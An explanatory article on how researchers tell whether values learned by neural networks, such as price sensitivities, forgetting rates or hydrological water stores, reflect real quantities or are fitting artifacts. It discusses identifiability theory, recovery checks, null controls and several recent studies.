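# Auditing the Parameters a Neural Network Learns: How to Tell Interpretable Structure from Fitting Artifacts

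## What it means to read a parameter inside a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program adjusts them until the function's outputs come close to known examples. In most networks, nobody asks what a particular number means. In some fields, though, researchers name a few of the numbers after real quantities: a forgetting rate for each school topic, an infection share for each county, a temperature sensitivity for an ecosystem. After training, they read the values and report them as findings about pupils, epidemics or forests. This interpretation needs justification because training selects only for close predictions, and a number can improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with its name.

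### How training sets the numbers

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, passes the sum through a fixed curve, and sends the result to the next layer. The weights start at random values. The training program feeds in some examples, such as a few weeks of a shop's records, compares the outputs with the actual sales, and computes the loss, a single number that measures the size of the error. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this process with other examples, often for thousands of rounds.

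An ordinary trained weight has no fixed meaning. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) explains that swapping all the connections of two units in the same layer rearranges the weights without changing what the network computes. Even ten units can be ordered in more than three million ways. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) attributes a significant part of the redundancy in networks to symmetries of this kind. An interpretation of weight number 412 would therefore not carry over to a second training run.

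A named parameter cannot be swapped with its neighbours, because its designers have written it into an equation where it has one specific role. The equation determines what the parameter does in the calculation, but not whether anything in the world works that way. Kostanian and Beklaryan (2026) write that "naming a parameter 'forgetting rate' does not make it one" in *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model*, where they trained a model of learning on student records.

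### Where named parameters occur

Many of these parameters sit in hybrid models, which join a neural network to equations whose terms have a stated scientific meaning. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, use a standard formula for an ecosystem's respiration, the carbon dioxide it releases. The formula multiplies a base rate by Q10^((T − Tref)/10), where T is the air temperature and Tref a reference temperature, so Q10 is the factor by which respiration grows when the air warms by ten degrees. Training adjusts Q10, a single number, together with a network that computes the base rate from weather data. *GeoID-PINN* (2026) takes a similar approach to epidemics and learns weights for how strongly regions affect one another. Data from 64 Louisiana counties constrained the epidemic's overall growth more tightly than they did the individual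 weights.

Other models learn one value for each entity, such as a person, topic, product or shop. Kostanian and Beklaryan's model has a forgetting rate for each of 39 school topics. Retailers want to know how strongly demand for each item responds to its price. Garg (2026), in *Monodense Deep Neural Model for Determining Item Price Elasticity*, estimates this at Walmart from past sales, without an experiment comparing treated and untreated groups. *Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) computes such responses as the slopes of a single demand surface, which a network learned from a grocery chain's beer sales.

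In both of these settings the name comes before the value, but with large trained networks, such as language models, it often comes after. For each input, the units of a layer produce a list of values, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Researchers look for a direction in this space along which the points move when, say, a film review turns from complaint to praise, and then name that direction "sentiment". This work, called mechanistic interpretability, rests on what *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls working assumptions: that networks encode internal variables in their activations, that successive layers combine these "features" into "circuits", and that the circuits carry out algorithms people can understand. Building a network in the shape of a known algorithm does not remove the need for these assumptions because, as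 *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out, what a trained network computes depends on its learned weights as well as its layout.

### A price sensitivity for each shop

An invented example shows how a value can be useful and still misnamed. A chain sells the same bottle of juice in several shops and wants to forecast weekly sales. Its analysts write

predicted sales = B × price^(−s)

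where B is the output of a neural network that reads the date and the weather and is the same for all shops, and s is a separate number for each shop, labelled "price sensitivity". With s = 1, doubling the price halves sales. With s = 2, doubling the price cuts them to a quarter.

The juice costs €2 in nearly every week. North Street sells about 200 bottles a week and South Street about 100. Training gives B = 400, with s = 1 for North and s = 2 for South. These values match the sales, since 400 / 2 = 200 and 400 / 2² = 100, and the analysts report that customers in South Street are twice as sensitive to price.

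South Street's customers may really be more sensitive to price, perhaps because there is a discount supermarket next door where they can go when the juice gets more expensive. But South Street could also be half the size of North Street, with customers who respond to prices in exactly the same way. The formula has no term for shop size, and only s can differ between the shops, so training adjusts s to account for the difference in average sales, and the forecasts are just as good. The two explanations predict different sales only at a different price. At €1, the fitted formula gives 400 bottles in both shops, whereas a half-size South Street with a true sensitivity of 1 would sell 200. Neither shop has ever charged €1, so the sales records cannot show which explanation is right.

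This kind of transfer is easy to produce in realistic conditions. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, Iyer (2026) generated weekly store sales with known effects for every price cut and promotion, then trained four models without usable price information. Promotions usually coincided with price cuts. The models estimated the effect of promotions at 1.95 to 2.37 times its true size, yet their forecasts for the weeks with cuts or promotions still totaled 88% to 93% of actual sales.

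### The terms, applied to the shops

*Fit* is how closely a model's predictions match recorded data, preferably data not used in training. The shop formula fits the €2 weeks equally well whichever story about South Street is true.

A *fitting artifact* is a learned value that comes from the model's structure, the training procedure or the sampling of the data, rather than from what the parameter is named after. South Street's value of 2 is an artifact if it arises only because the shop is small.

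A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the starting weights. One seed may give North and South sensitivities of 1 and 2, and another 2 and 3, with identical forecasts, because B can double from 400 to 800 to compensate. Researchers therefore often retrain with several seeds. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) treats agreement between runs from different random starts as a sign that the data determine the parameters. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this sign is weak. Its hybrid model learns from the total water that land gives off to the air and must infer what share passes through plants. The estimates from ten models that differed only in their seed fell within a band 0.031 wide,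 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers pushed the ten models apart during training, the band grew to 0.491, and every model still fitted the test data better than the worst of the original ten.

A parameter has *structural identifiability* if perfect, noise-free observation would determine it uniquely. Suppose the chain repairs its formula by adding a size for each shop, but the juice stays at exactly €2. South Street could then have size 1 and sensitivity 2, or size ½ and sensitivity 1, and no amount of perfect data at that price would distinguish the two. Varying the price would resolve this, unless the network that computes B also takes the price as an input. In that case, the network can multiply B by price^c for any number c while s rises by c, and every forecast stays the same at every price. Cohrs and colleagues show this for Q10, where a flexible enough network can absorb any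 part of the temperature effect.

*Practical identifiability* means that the noisy, finite data at hand determine the parameter precisely enough to be useful. If the juice price moves between €1.95 and €2.05, a sensitivity of 1 implies a drop in South Street's sales of about 5 bottles a week, and a sensitivity of 2 implies a drop of about 10. But sales of 100 bottles easily swing by 10 from one week to the next by chance, so a few months of records will not be enough to distinguish the two sensitivities. How much precision is enough depends on the use. Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Think before you fit*, require only that the uncertainty be acceptably low.

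*Misspecification* means that the process that generated the data differs from the one the model assumes. The original formula is misspecified if shops differ in size, and more weeks of data at €2 would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value for South Street. Van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska (2026) warn in *When Everyone Can Build a Model* that a good fit can hide misspecification in hybrid models, because the flexible learned part can compensate for errors in the equations.

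A *null control* is a rerun of the analysis on a case where the claimed structure is known to be absent. The analysts could shuffle each shop's prices across the weeks, leave the sales unchanged, and train again. Shuffling removes any real response to price, so if South Street still comes out one point above North Street, the gap did not come from price. For values found inside a finished network, the usual control is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could sort film reviews by sentiment to some degree using the activations of an untrained language model. Its title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

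### Three checks and a separate question

Researchers who want to show that a learned value is more than an artifact mostly rely on three kinds of evidence.

One check is parameter recovery. The analysts invent fifty shops, give each a sensitivity between 0.5 and 3, generate sales from the formula with some noise, and train the model on those sales without showing it the sensitivities. Then they compare the learned values with the true ones. The check is meant to catch a method that cannot find the values even when they exist, either because the data don't determine them or because the training procedure gets stuck. Sometimes it is the only possible comparison with a known answer. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, built a small network that learns how people weigh seven ethical criteria when they divide scarce humanitarian aid. No record exists of anyone's true weights, so Nowak generated 5.6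 million artificial survey sessions from weights fixed in advance and tested whether the network recovered them.

Researchers also check whether the learned values differ between entities. If all the chain's shops come out at 1.4, apart from rounding error, the parameter has collapsed into a single average for the chain, and the label "South Street's sensitivity" adds no information.

The remaining check compares the learned values with an external variable, a measurement of the entities that was not used in training. This helps detect values that differ clearly from shop to shop but correspond to nothing outside the model. For the shops, the variable could be the number of rival supermarkets within walking distance, since customers with alternatives should react more to price. To see whether the agreement beats chance, the analysts randomly reassign the learned sensitivities among the shops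 thousands of times and count how often the random match is as good as the real one.

None of this shows whether the value is causal, meaning that it gives the change in sales that would follow if the chain itself changed the price. Van Aalst and colleagues use the notation of causal inference to distinguish the sales expected on seeing a price of x, P(Y | X = x), from the sales expected after setting the price to x, P(Y | do(X = x)). If South Street's manager cuts the price before street festivals that are missing from the network's data, sales jump partly because of the crowds, and s comes out too high for anyone planning a price cut in an ordinary week. The causal effect also depends on whether the price change is temporary or lasting. In Iyer's generated data, the true elasticity (the percentage change in sales per one percent change in price) was −2.5 for a temporary cut and −0.5 for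 a lasting change. The neural network estimated about −2.4 for a lasting change, even in the version of the data where promotions fell at random.

### Where the three views part

Researchers disagree about what would justify the analysts in calling South Street's 2 a price sensitivity. One view is that a reading that passes the checks can be accepted provisionally, like any other scientific measurement. Nowak's trial on planted data takes this approach, though Nowak adds that on real preference data "any model output is a hypothesis".

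Kostanian and Beklaryan require that, before running the checks, the analysts show that prices in South Street varied in a way that leaves only one value of s possible, because an artifact can also pass a comparison with outside measurements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* supports a third position, that an explanation is a simplified stand-in for a complicated system and its worth depends on how well it answers questions chosen in advance. On this view, South Street's 2 summarizes the shop in terms of one formula. It may work well for next week's order at €2 and fail for a sale at €1.

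## The view that a parameter may be read once it passes tests

People who favor reading tested parameters argue that a named parameter can change the predictions only through its own term in the equation, whereas an ordinary weight can take on any role that lowers the loss. There are therefore fewer ways to misread a named parameter's value, and researchers can test for the rest. For example, they can use synthetic data to check whether the training procedure misses the right values, and outside measurements to check whether a quantity follows the wrong process. People who hold this view do not require proof that the data allow only one value, because in many fields nobody can supply it.

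### What the equation contributes

*Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity* (Farrell, Liang and Misra, 2020) shows what an equation adds, using data from a South African lender that mailed loan offers at randomly assigned interest rates. Of 40,507 high-risk customers, 2,371 applied. The economists estimated how the share of customers who apply changes with the rate, using a smoothed random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network and a standard economic formula. All three gave plausible curves over the rates on offer, but their predictions differed at rates the lender had never tried. The forest's curve is flat beyond the highest rate in the data, so predicted revenue keeps growing with the rate and the best rate is infinite, while the formula gave a reasonable best rate.

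The formula is

probability of applying = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁ + θ₂r))

where r is the interest rate, θ₁ a customer's general willingness to apply and θ₂ the sensitivity to the rate. When θ₂ is negative, the probability falls smoothly towards zero as the rate rises, so no value of θ₂ can produce a bump in the curve or a flat stretch at high demand.

To let customers differ, Farrell and colleagues replace θ₁ and θ₂ with the outputs of a neural network, θ₁(x) and θ₂(x), where x is a customer's characteristics. The formula turns these outputs and the interest rate into a probability, and training adjusts the network until the probabilities match the customers' decisions. The interest rate enters only the formula, so the network cannot absorb part of the rate's effect, as a network given the price could in the juice example. Farrell and colleagues conclude that θ₂(x) keeps the meaning θ₂ had in the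 ordinary formula, now for customers with characteristics x.

This holds only if the formula is right, and the lending data could not show whether it was, because the neural network's curve closely resembled the formula's over the rates offered. The reason to trust the formula at other rates comes from outside the data, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge when they write that "structure comes from economic theory".

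### Error margins for learned parameters

A reading also needs an error margin. The obvious method is to average the network's values over all customers and compute an interval as if those values were exact. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024), which applies the same framework to choices between distinct options, explains that simple methods of this kind need strong conditions that deep networks are unlikely to meet. Farrell and colleagues therefore correct each customer's contribution to the average:

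ψ = H − H_θ · Λ(x)⁻¹ · ℓ_θ

H is the quantity of interest, such as the change in the probability of applying when the rate rises slightly. ℓ_θ is the slope of the loss at the customer's actual decision, which shows which way that decision would push θ₁ and θ₂. Λ(x) is the average curvature of the loss among customers of the same type. Where the loss is nearly flat, their decisions carry little information about the parameters, and the inverse of Λ(x) makes the correction large. H_θ converts an error in the parameters into an error in H. The average of ψ is the estimate, and the spread of ψ gives the interval. Small errors in the network's values largely cancel out of this average. The economists also split the customers into 20 groups and computed ψ for each group with networks trained on the other 19, so no customer's decision influenced the parameters used for that customer.

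At the average interest rate, an increase of one percentage point lowered the application rate by 0.26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.35. A simple model that assumed everyone was equally sensitive to the interest rate gave 0.25. The correction mattered more for profit. If the lender offered every customer the rate that the model calculated as most profitable, it would earn an estimated 4.95 cents per $1 loan offered. That estimate lies outside the uncorrected method's interval.

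These intervals apply to averages and give no margin of error for a single customer's θ₂. A retailer using the method could therefore report an interval for the average price sensitivity of its shops, but not for South Street's.

The guarantee also rests on several assumptions. The data and the parameters must stay within fixed bounds, and the parameters must change smoothly with continuous characteristics such as age. Only one set of parameter functions may minimize the expected loss, and the loss must rise measurably as the functions move away from it. Λ(x) must be invertible for every type of customer. This usually requires the interest rate to vary among customers with the same characteristics, which the lender ensured by assigning rates at random. Data from a shop that always charges €2 would fail this condition. Farrell and colleagues assume that the parameters are unique, and they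 recommend examining the estimated Λ(x) to see where this assumption may fail.

### A population with an answer key

The lending data came from a randomized experiment that other economists had already analyzed. Nowak had nothing comparable for AllotNet, which is meant to learn from Allot, a questionnaire of 27 dilemmas in which the aid budget cannot cover everyone in need. He is keeping the names of the questionnaire's seven ethical criteria secret until August 2030 so that future participants do not learn what it measures.

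AllotNet describes each option by 15 features. Seven are scores on the ethical criteria, five mark the recipient's group, one measures how closely the recipient resembles the participant, and two mark the choices to refuse everyone or to split the money. The model contains eight "experts", each a list of 15 weights that stands for one moral outlook. A small network called the gate mixes the experts according to the participant's context, including country, language and speed of answering. The utility of option a is

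u_a = Σ_k g_k (x_a · B_k) + 0.3 × c(x_a, context)

where x_a is the list of features, B_k the weights of expert k, and g_k the share that the gate gives to that expert. The probability of choosing an option is e^(u_a), divided by the sum of the same expression over all available options. With two options whose utilities differ by 1, the better one has a 73% chance.

Of the 23,550 numbers in the whole model, the 120 in B are the ones to read. The last term, c, is a network that corrects for patterns the weighted sums miss. It receives the same features as the experts, so it could in principle take over some of their work. Nowak relies on training to prevent this. The correction stays off for the first two of six passes through the data, and a penalty keeps its weights small afterwards.

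Nowak wrote an answer key before training to find out whether that was enough. It contains eight moral types, each with its own criteria weights, degree of randomness and answering habits. Five regional groups mix these types in different proportions. The key also includes deliberate biases, such as a preference for people like oneself that is weak overall and concentrated in a minority. The simulated participants answered through the questionnaire's real software and produced about 98 million usable choices. AllotNet passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had set in advance.

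Some of the passes are strong evidence. The experts' combined weights ranked the seven criteria in exactly the planted order, and the preference for one's own group appeared mainly in one of the eight experts. The model recovered one of two planted cultural differences at its true value but overestimated the other, which still passed because the test only required it to exceed a threshold well below the planted value. Another check compared how well the choices in two groups of sessions revealed the true weights. It passed despite no real difference between them, because its condition allowed the supposedly better group to be slightly worse.

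AllotNet also sorted the participants into their moral types without receiving the types as labels. The match scored 0.671 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This sorting was easier than it would be for types that differed only in their morals, because each planted type also has its own answering habits and the gate receives measures of those habits, such as decision times and the share of skipped questions. All the training runs used the same seed, so they do not show how much the weights would change with another.

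### How good a score can be

AllotNet predicted 70.6% of choices correctly. By itself this number says little, because the simulated people choose partly at random and no model could predict them perfectly. Researchers therefore compare a score with its noise ceiling, the score that a perfect model would get on the same noisy data. Nowak calculates it for a separate part of AllotNet, which predicts how a household's food consumption, assets and debts change after it receives aid:

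ceiling = 1 − (variance of the noise / variance of the recorded outcomes)

For assets, the simulator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the recorded changes have a standard deviation of 0.065. The ceiling on explained variance is therefore 1 − 0.04²/0.065², or about 0.62. AllotNet explained 0.617 of the variance, which is 99% of the ceiling. An earlier draft called this result moderate because 38% of the variance remained unexplained, although almost all of it was noise.

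Comparing a score with its ceiling also prevents readers from judging a model too harshly. When Nowak retrained this part on a wider range of aid payments, its score for assets fell to 0.535. Smaller payments have smaller effects, so noise made up more of the data and the ceiling fell to 0.537. Judged by the raw score alone, the model had become much worse, but its score was slightly closer to the ceiling than before.

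A test can also be too easy to pass. AllotNet's planner, which distributes a budget among households, achieved 99.4% of the welfare of a planner that knew the simulator's true effects. That result would mean little if every plan worked about equally well. Nowak had therefore confirmed before training that good targeting in the simulated world produced 1.39 times the welfare of an equal split.

### Reading a river model's stores

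Hydrologists can compare a model's internal values with real measurements instead of relying on invented data. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) with PECAN, a neural network for a snowy river basin in Colorado. PECAN divides the basin into squares four kilometres wide. In each square, rain and snowfall enter a fast store, which passes some of its water to a slow store. Both stores release water to the river. A separate outflow, the loss flux, removes water that never reaches the river, mainly because it evaporates from the ground or passes through plants into the air (evapotranspiration).

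The researchers trained PECAN only on the daily flow at two river gauges. In the strict version, all the water must come from precipitation, and the fast store releases a fraction o of its water and keeps the remaining 1 − o. The relaxed version keeps 1 − o − G, where G can be negative, so the model can create water as well as remove it. At the basin's outlet, the strict version scored 0.76 and the relaxed one 0.81, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow. VIC, an established physical simulation, scored 0.78.

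The stores did best when compared with soil moisture. Averaged over the basin, they correlated with a satellite-based soil moisture record at up to 0.8. In the strict version, the fast store followed moisture near the surface more closely and the slow store followed moisture around the roots, as their names suggest. In the relaxed version, which predicted the river better, both stores followed the root zone more closely, so they were less clearly separated. However, the satellite record shows the wettest soil in the southwest, while PECAN stored most of its water along the western ridge and in the southeast. The stores resembled VIC's simulated soil moisture more closely, and Wang and colleagues point out that the satellite product is coarse and depends heavily on a land model when the ground is frozen.

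The stores corresponded less well to the snowpack, and the loss flux did not behave like evapotranspiration. Its monthly values correlated with precipitation at more than 0.9, with snow at 0.37 in the strict version and 0.63 in the relaxed one, and only weakly or negatively with evapotranspiration. The evapotranspiration figures came from VIC, not from measurements, but the mismatch is clear even without them because the loss flux peaked around February and almost vanished in summer, when plants use the most water.

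PECAN was discarding the winter's snow. By June, the strict version was losing almost no water and its outlets were wide open, yet it still predicted too little flow, so its stores must have been short of water. The relaxed version made up the shortage by creating water in May and June. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training setup contributed. Every training sample started with empty stores, and the strict version's samples covered 60 days, so its predictions for June used no snowfall from before April. However, longer samples do not seem to be enough, since the relaxed version trained on 180-day samples and still developed no clearer snow store.

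### The case against demanding a proof

The flow at two gauges probably does not determine how much water sits in each of PECAN's stores, and nobody has proved that it does. Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, fitted small networks of water stores to 513 American catchments. They compared designs with fixed routes from snow to river with designs that learn how to combine the stores, and the two approaches selected the same detailed design in only 173 catchments. If hydrologists had to prove that a model's stores were unique before reading them, they could read very few models.

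A proof would also establish less than it seems to, because it doesn't show that the equations are correct. If the juice chain had varied its prices, the original formula would have had a single best value for South Street, but that value would still have been wrong because the formula was misspecified. A comparison with the shops' floor areas might have revealed the mistake.

PECAN is a good example of what researchers can learn without a proof. By taking the name of the loss flux literally, Wang and colleagues discovered that the model loses its snow, in which months this happens, and why the river forecasts were less accurate. This is a strong argument for comparing internal values with measurements early, but weaker support for trusting a value that passes, since a store can follow soil moisture through the seasons simply because both rise when it rains.

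### What would make them withdraw a reading

Wang and colleagues intended the loss flux to represent evapotranspiration and similar losses, but after the comparison they concluded that it also includes snow that the stores fail to retain. They now advise against equating any learned state, including the stores that matched soil moisture, with a physical quantity without further validation.

In some of their networks, Wang and Gupta combine a unit prepared for snow with one prepared for soil, then retrain both on river flow alone. Because retraining can change what each unit does, they stop calling the units literal snow and soil stores. Before using those names again, they would want to train and test the model on measurements of snow, soil moisture or groundwater as well as flow.

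Nowak describes his result as "identifiability, not discovery". The simulated people come in eight types, matching AllotNet's eight experts, and weigh the criteria in the same linear way as those experts, so the model had the right form from the start. Real people may weigh the criteria differently and will provide far less data. Nowak cites a rule of thumb of 50 observations per network weight, which comes to about 118,000 choices for the correction network alone, whereas the real study will yield several thousand per group of participants. He has therefore committed to comparing AllotNet with a simpler statistical model on the real answers and publishing the outcome even if AllotNet's design does not carry over.

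Nowak also discounts agreement that his own design choices helped produce. On three household surveys, AllotNet's score for a household's need correlated with a standard measure of food consumption at 0.41 to 0.60 in a first run and at 0.70 to 0.80 in a later one. But food consumption is one of the inputs to the score, and he had reduced the weight of unreliable inputs after seeing the first results on the same surveys. On a fourth survey, which had no usable income data, the correlation was 0.29.

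Farrell and colleagues would have to give up their reading of a parameter if the interest rate hardly varied among similar customers, which they can check using the estimated Λ(x). A wrong formula is harder to detect. They suggest testing a restricted model against one that can take any shape, but leave developing such a test to future work. They also warn that the more flexible model can lead to worse decisions even when the data favor it, so the lender could not choose a curve based on a failed test alone.

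## The view that a parameter must first be shown to be unique

Kostanian and Beklaryan want uniqueness settled before any other check. For their own forgetting rates, they start with a theorem on when the rates are unique. They put uniqueness first because a comparison with outside measurements tests only the value that training returned. If other values fit the data equally well, training could have returned one of them, and the comparison might have come out differently.

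The juice chain's sales at €2 could not show whether South Street's sensitivity was 1 or 2. An outside measurement might still favor 2, but then all the evidence for choosing 2 would come from the measurement, not the trained model. People who hold this view say that hydrologists who cannot prove that their water stores are unique should report less, such as a combination of quantities that the river's flow does determine.

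### Two sets of weights, one function

The smallest neural network that shows the problem has one unit. Most modern networks use some version of the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight v, the network computes

output = v × max(0, w × x)

With w = 2 and v = 3, an input of 5 becomes 10 inside the unit and 30 at the output. With w = 1 and v = 6, the same input becomes 5 inside the unit and still 30 at the output. Negative inputs give 0 in both cases, so the two networks give the same output for every input. In general, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change what the network computes.

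Some properties stay the same under this rescaling. The product of the weights is 6 in both networks, and the incoming weight has to be positive, because with −2 and −3 the unit would respond to negative inputs instead. If the unit also adds a constant, the input at which it switches on is fixed too. For example, 3 × max(0, 2x − 4) and 6 × max(0, x − 2) both start to rise at x = 2. A researcher could report any of these, but not w by itself.

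Suppose the juice chain gives each shop one such unit and names w its "price sensitivity". North Street and South Street both have a product of 6. One training run may return 2 and 3 for North and 1 and 6 for South, and another may swap these values between the shops. The forecasts would be identical, but the analysts would rank the shops' price sensitivity in opposite orders. A correlation between price sensitivity and the number of rival supermarkets could also appear in one run but not the other.

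Forcing a single answer is easy. Many training programs penalize the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the pair 2 and 3, and 37 for 1 and 6. The sum is smallest, at 12, when both weights equal √6, or about 2.45. With a small penalty of this kind, every successful run would return nearly the same w, but that choice of w would come from the penalty, not from the customer data.

### What the theorems on ReLU networks establish

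In larger networks, reordering and rescaling are sometimes not the only weight changes that leave the function unchanged. For example, two units with incoming weights of 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 4 together compute 6 × max(0, x), and they would compute the same function with outgoing weights of 3 and 3. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, give a condition that excludes such cases. If a network meets it, any other network with the same layers and units that computes the same function on a suitable set of inputs must have the same weights, up to reordering and positive rescaling.

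The proof relies on the shape of a ReLU network's function, which consists of flat pieces joined at folds. Each fold marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off, and its position determines that unit's weights up to scale. The mathematicians recover the weights one layer at a time. In the 1990s, others proved similar results for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give interpretation as one reason uniqueness matters, since the features inside a layer mean more if only one set of weights could have produced them.

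They also show that if such a network generated the data, any network of the same design that predicts the data perfectly must have recovered its weights. But pupils and rivers are not ReLU networks, and nobody observes their behavior on every input in a region.

*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022), a second paper by the same mathematicians, is closer to practice because it starts from a finite list of inputs and gives conditions that a computer can check. The conditions concern whether the weights could be changed slightly, other than by rescaling, without changing any of the outputs for those inputs. Because the check covers only nearby weights, a network can pass even when a very different set of weights fits just as well.

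These theorems also assume that two networks produce exactly equal outputs, whereas noisy data can show at most that the outputs are close. Uniqueness does not guarantee that close outputs come from close weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues treat that guarantee as a separate and stronger property, called inverse stability. Earlier work showed that it can fail badly, by constructing networks whose outputs shrink to zero while the weights needed to produce them grow without limit. So a uniqueness theorem for ReLU weights does not establish practical identifiability.

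### Flexibility without uniqueness

Statisticians usually treat non-uniqueness as a defect. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025), in *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models*, connect it with what networks do well. They compare a standard logistic curve with a network that has one hidden unit:

logistic model: σ(α + βx)

network: γ + δ × σ(α + βx)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The logistic model has two parameters, and different values always give different curves. In the network, setting δ to 0 removes the unit's contribution, so with γ at ½ the curve is a flat line at ½ whatever α and β are. It would then be a mistake to read β as a sensitivity.

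The extra parameters also let the network fit relations that a logistic curve misses. Suppose people of average age take the bus slightly less than half the time, and young and old people take it slightly more often, by equal amounts. A logistic curve can only rise, fall or stay level, so any tilt that improves the fit for old people worsens it for young people. If the differences are small enough, the best logistic curve is flat, and the model shows no relation with age. The network can fit the data better than a flat line by adding a small step for old people, even without one for young people.

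Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that, under mild conditions, the best-fitting network always captures some of the relation between two variables if there is one. But they also prove that for any smooth model that satisfies their uniqueness conditions, there is some real relation for which the best fit is a constant. They conclude that the lack of identifiability distinguishes networks from other models of this type.

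Non-uniqueness does not by itself make a model more flexible. Writing the logistic slope as β₁ + β₂ would make the parameters non-unique without adding any new curves. But the result does make it unreasonable to demand that every weight in a network be unique, and few people who interpret named parameters need that much. Farrell and colleagues, for instance, assume that a borrower's sensitivity to the interest rate is unique, without requiring the same of the weights in the network that computes it.

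### Consistent and correct

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse when runs with different seeds agree. A model is *statistically identifiable* if training produces the same internal representation every time, and *structurally identifiable* if that representation also matches whatever generated the data. This meaning of "structural" is stricter than the one in the shop example, which required only that perfect observation leave a single possible value.

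In slightly simplified form, the two conditions are

statistical: ‖f − h(f′)‖ ≤ ε

structural: ‖h(f) − u‖ ≤ ε

where f and f′ are the representations from any two best-fitting runs, h is a permitted transformation such as a rotation, ε is the tolerance, and u is the hidden source of the data. More seeds provide more pairs of f and f′ to compare. They provide no information about u.

Ordinary regression shows that a parameter can be unique without describing the true relation. Suppose the true relation is y = x², and a straight line is fitted to the points at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best-fitting line is y = 3x − 1. Its slope of 3 is unique, reproducible and correct as a description of that line, but it isn't the rate at which y responds to x, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 6 at x = 3. Nelson and colleagues also use misspecified regression as an example in which the coefficients are statistically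 identifiable but the true function is not structurally identifiable.

Agreement between seeds may not even establish consistency. Consistency is a condition on all best-fitting solutions, and a handful of runs may reach only a few of them, as the ten models of Gikalo and colleagues did.

How closely two trained models should agree also depends on which transformations are allowed when comparing them. Roeder and colleagues proved that two models in a broad class that includes GPT-2 have the same final representations up to a linear transformation if their predictions are identical and the possible outputs are varied enough. Nelson and colleagues extended results of this kind to earlier layers and measured the agreement between pairs of trained models. For two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, matching the representations unit by unit left an average error of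 0.219 times the representation's diameter. Allowing a rotation reduced the error to 0.150, and any linear transformation to 0.131. The representation space as a whole is therefore more reproducible than its individual units.

To show that a consistent result is also correct, Nelson and colleagues must assume that the hidden sources are independent and do not follow a bell curve, that the process turning them into data roughly preserves distances, and that the model reconstructs the data perfectly. Independent component analysis, a standard technique, can then separate the sources approximately, up to their order and signs. On four sets of images with known sources, it raised the average score, which measures whether each learned quantity encodes only one source, from 0.39 to 0.65. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption about distances is difficult to test.

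### Designing uniqueness into a layer

Designers don't have to accept whatever ambiguity a standard network has. Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026), in *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, built a layer whose named parameters are unique by construction. It works on graphs, meaning sets of nodes joined by links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node i has a feature x_i and a learned importance q_i, and the layer gives it the output z_i that minimizes

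Σ q_i (x_i − z_i)² + zᵀ p(L) z

The first term keeps each node's output close to its own feature, and more so when q_i is large. The second term pushes the outputs towards a pattern that depends on the links between nodes, which the matrix L describes. The learned curve p determines that pattern, for example whether linked nodes should have similar or different outputs.

Two linked nodes with features 12 and 0 are enough to show the effect. In this example, the second term is half the squared difference between their outputs, leaving out a tiny constant that the layer requires. If both nodes have an importance of 1, the outputs are 9 and 3. If the importance of the second node falls to ⅓, the outputs become 10 and 6, because its neighbor now has more influence on its output.

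Tremblay and colleagues write the whole operation as a matrix R that turns features into outputs:

R = (p(L) + Q)⁻¹ Q

where Q has the importances on its diagonal. Inverting R gives Q⁻¹ p(L) + I, with I the identity matrix. For a fixed p, two different sets of importances therefore cannot produce the same R, which is the paper's first uniqueness result. Its next result allows p to vary as well. Then one freedom remains: multiplying p and every importance by the same number leaves R as it was. In the example, halving both importances to ½ and ⅙ and halving the pull between the nodes still gives 10 and 6. This is harmless as long as researchers read only the ratios, because the first node remains three times as important as the second.

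The layer can also have several channels, each with its own importances and p. A weight matrix W mixes the features before they enter the channels. If every channel had a separate W, one channel's matrix could compensate for a change in another channel, much as the outgoing weight of a ReLU unit can make up for a smaller incoming one. Tremblay and colleagues make all channels share one W, so changing it to suit one channel alters the others too. For a given W, the channels are then unique up to their order and a rescaling of each. The proof requires the mixed features to contain as many independent columns as the graph has nodes, a condition that fails if all nodes have the same feature.

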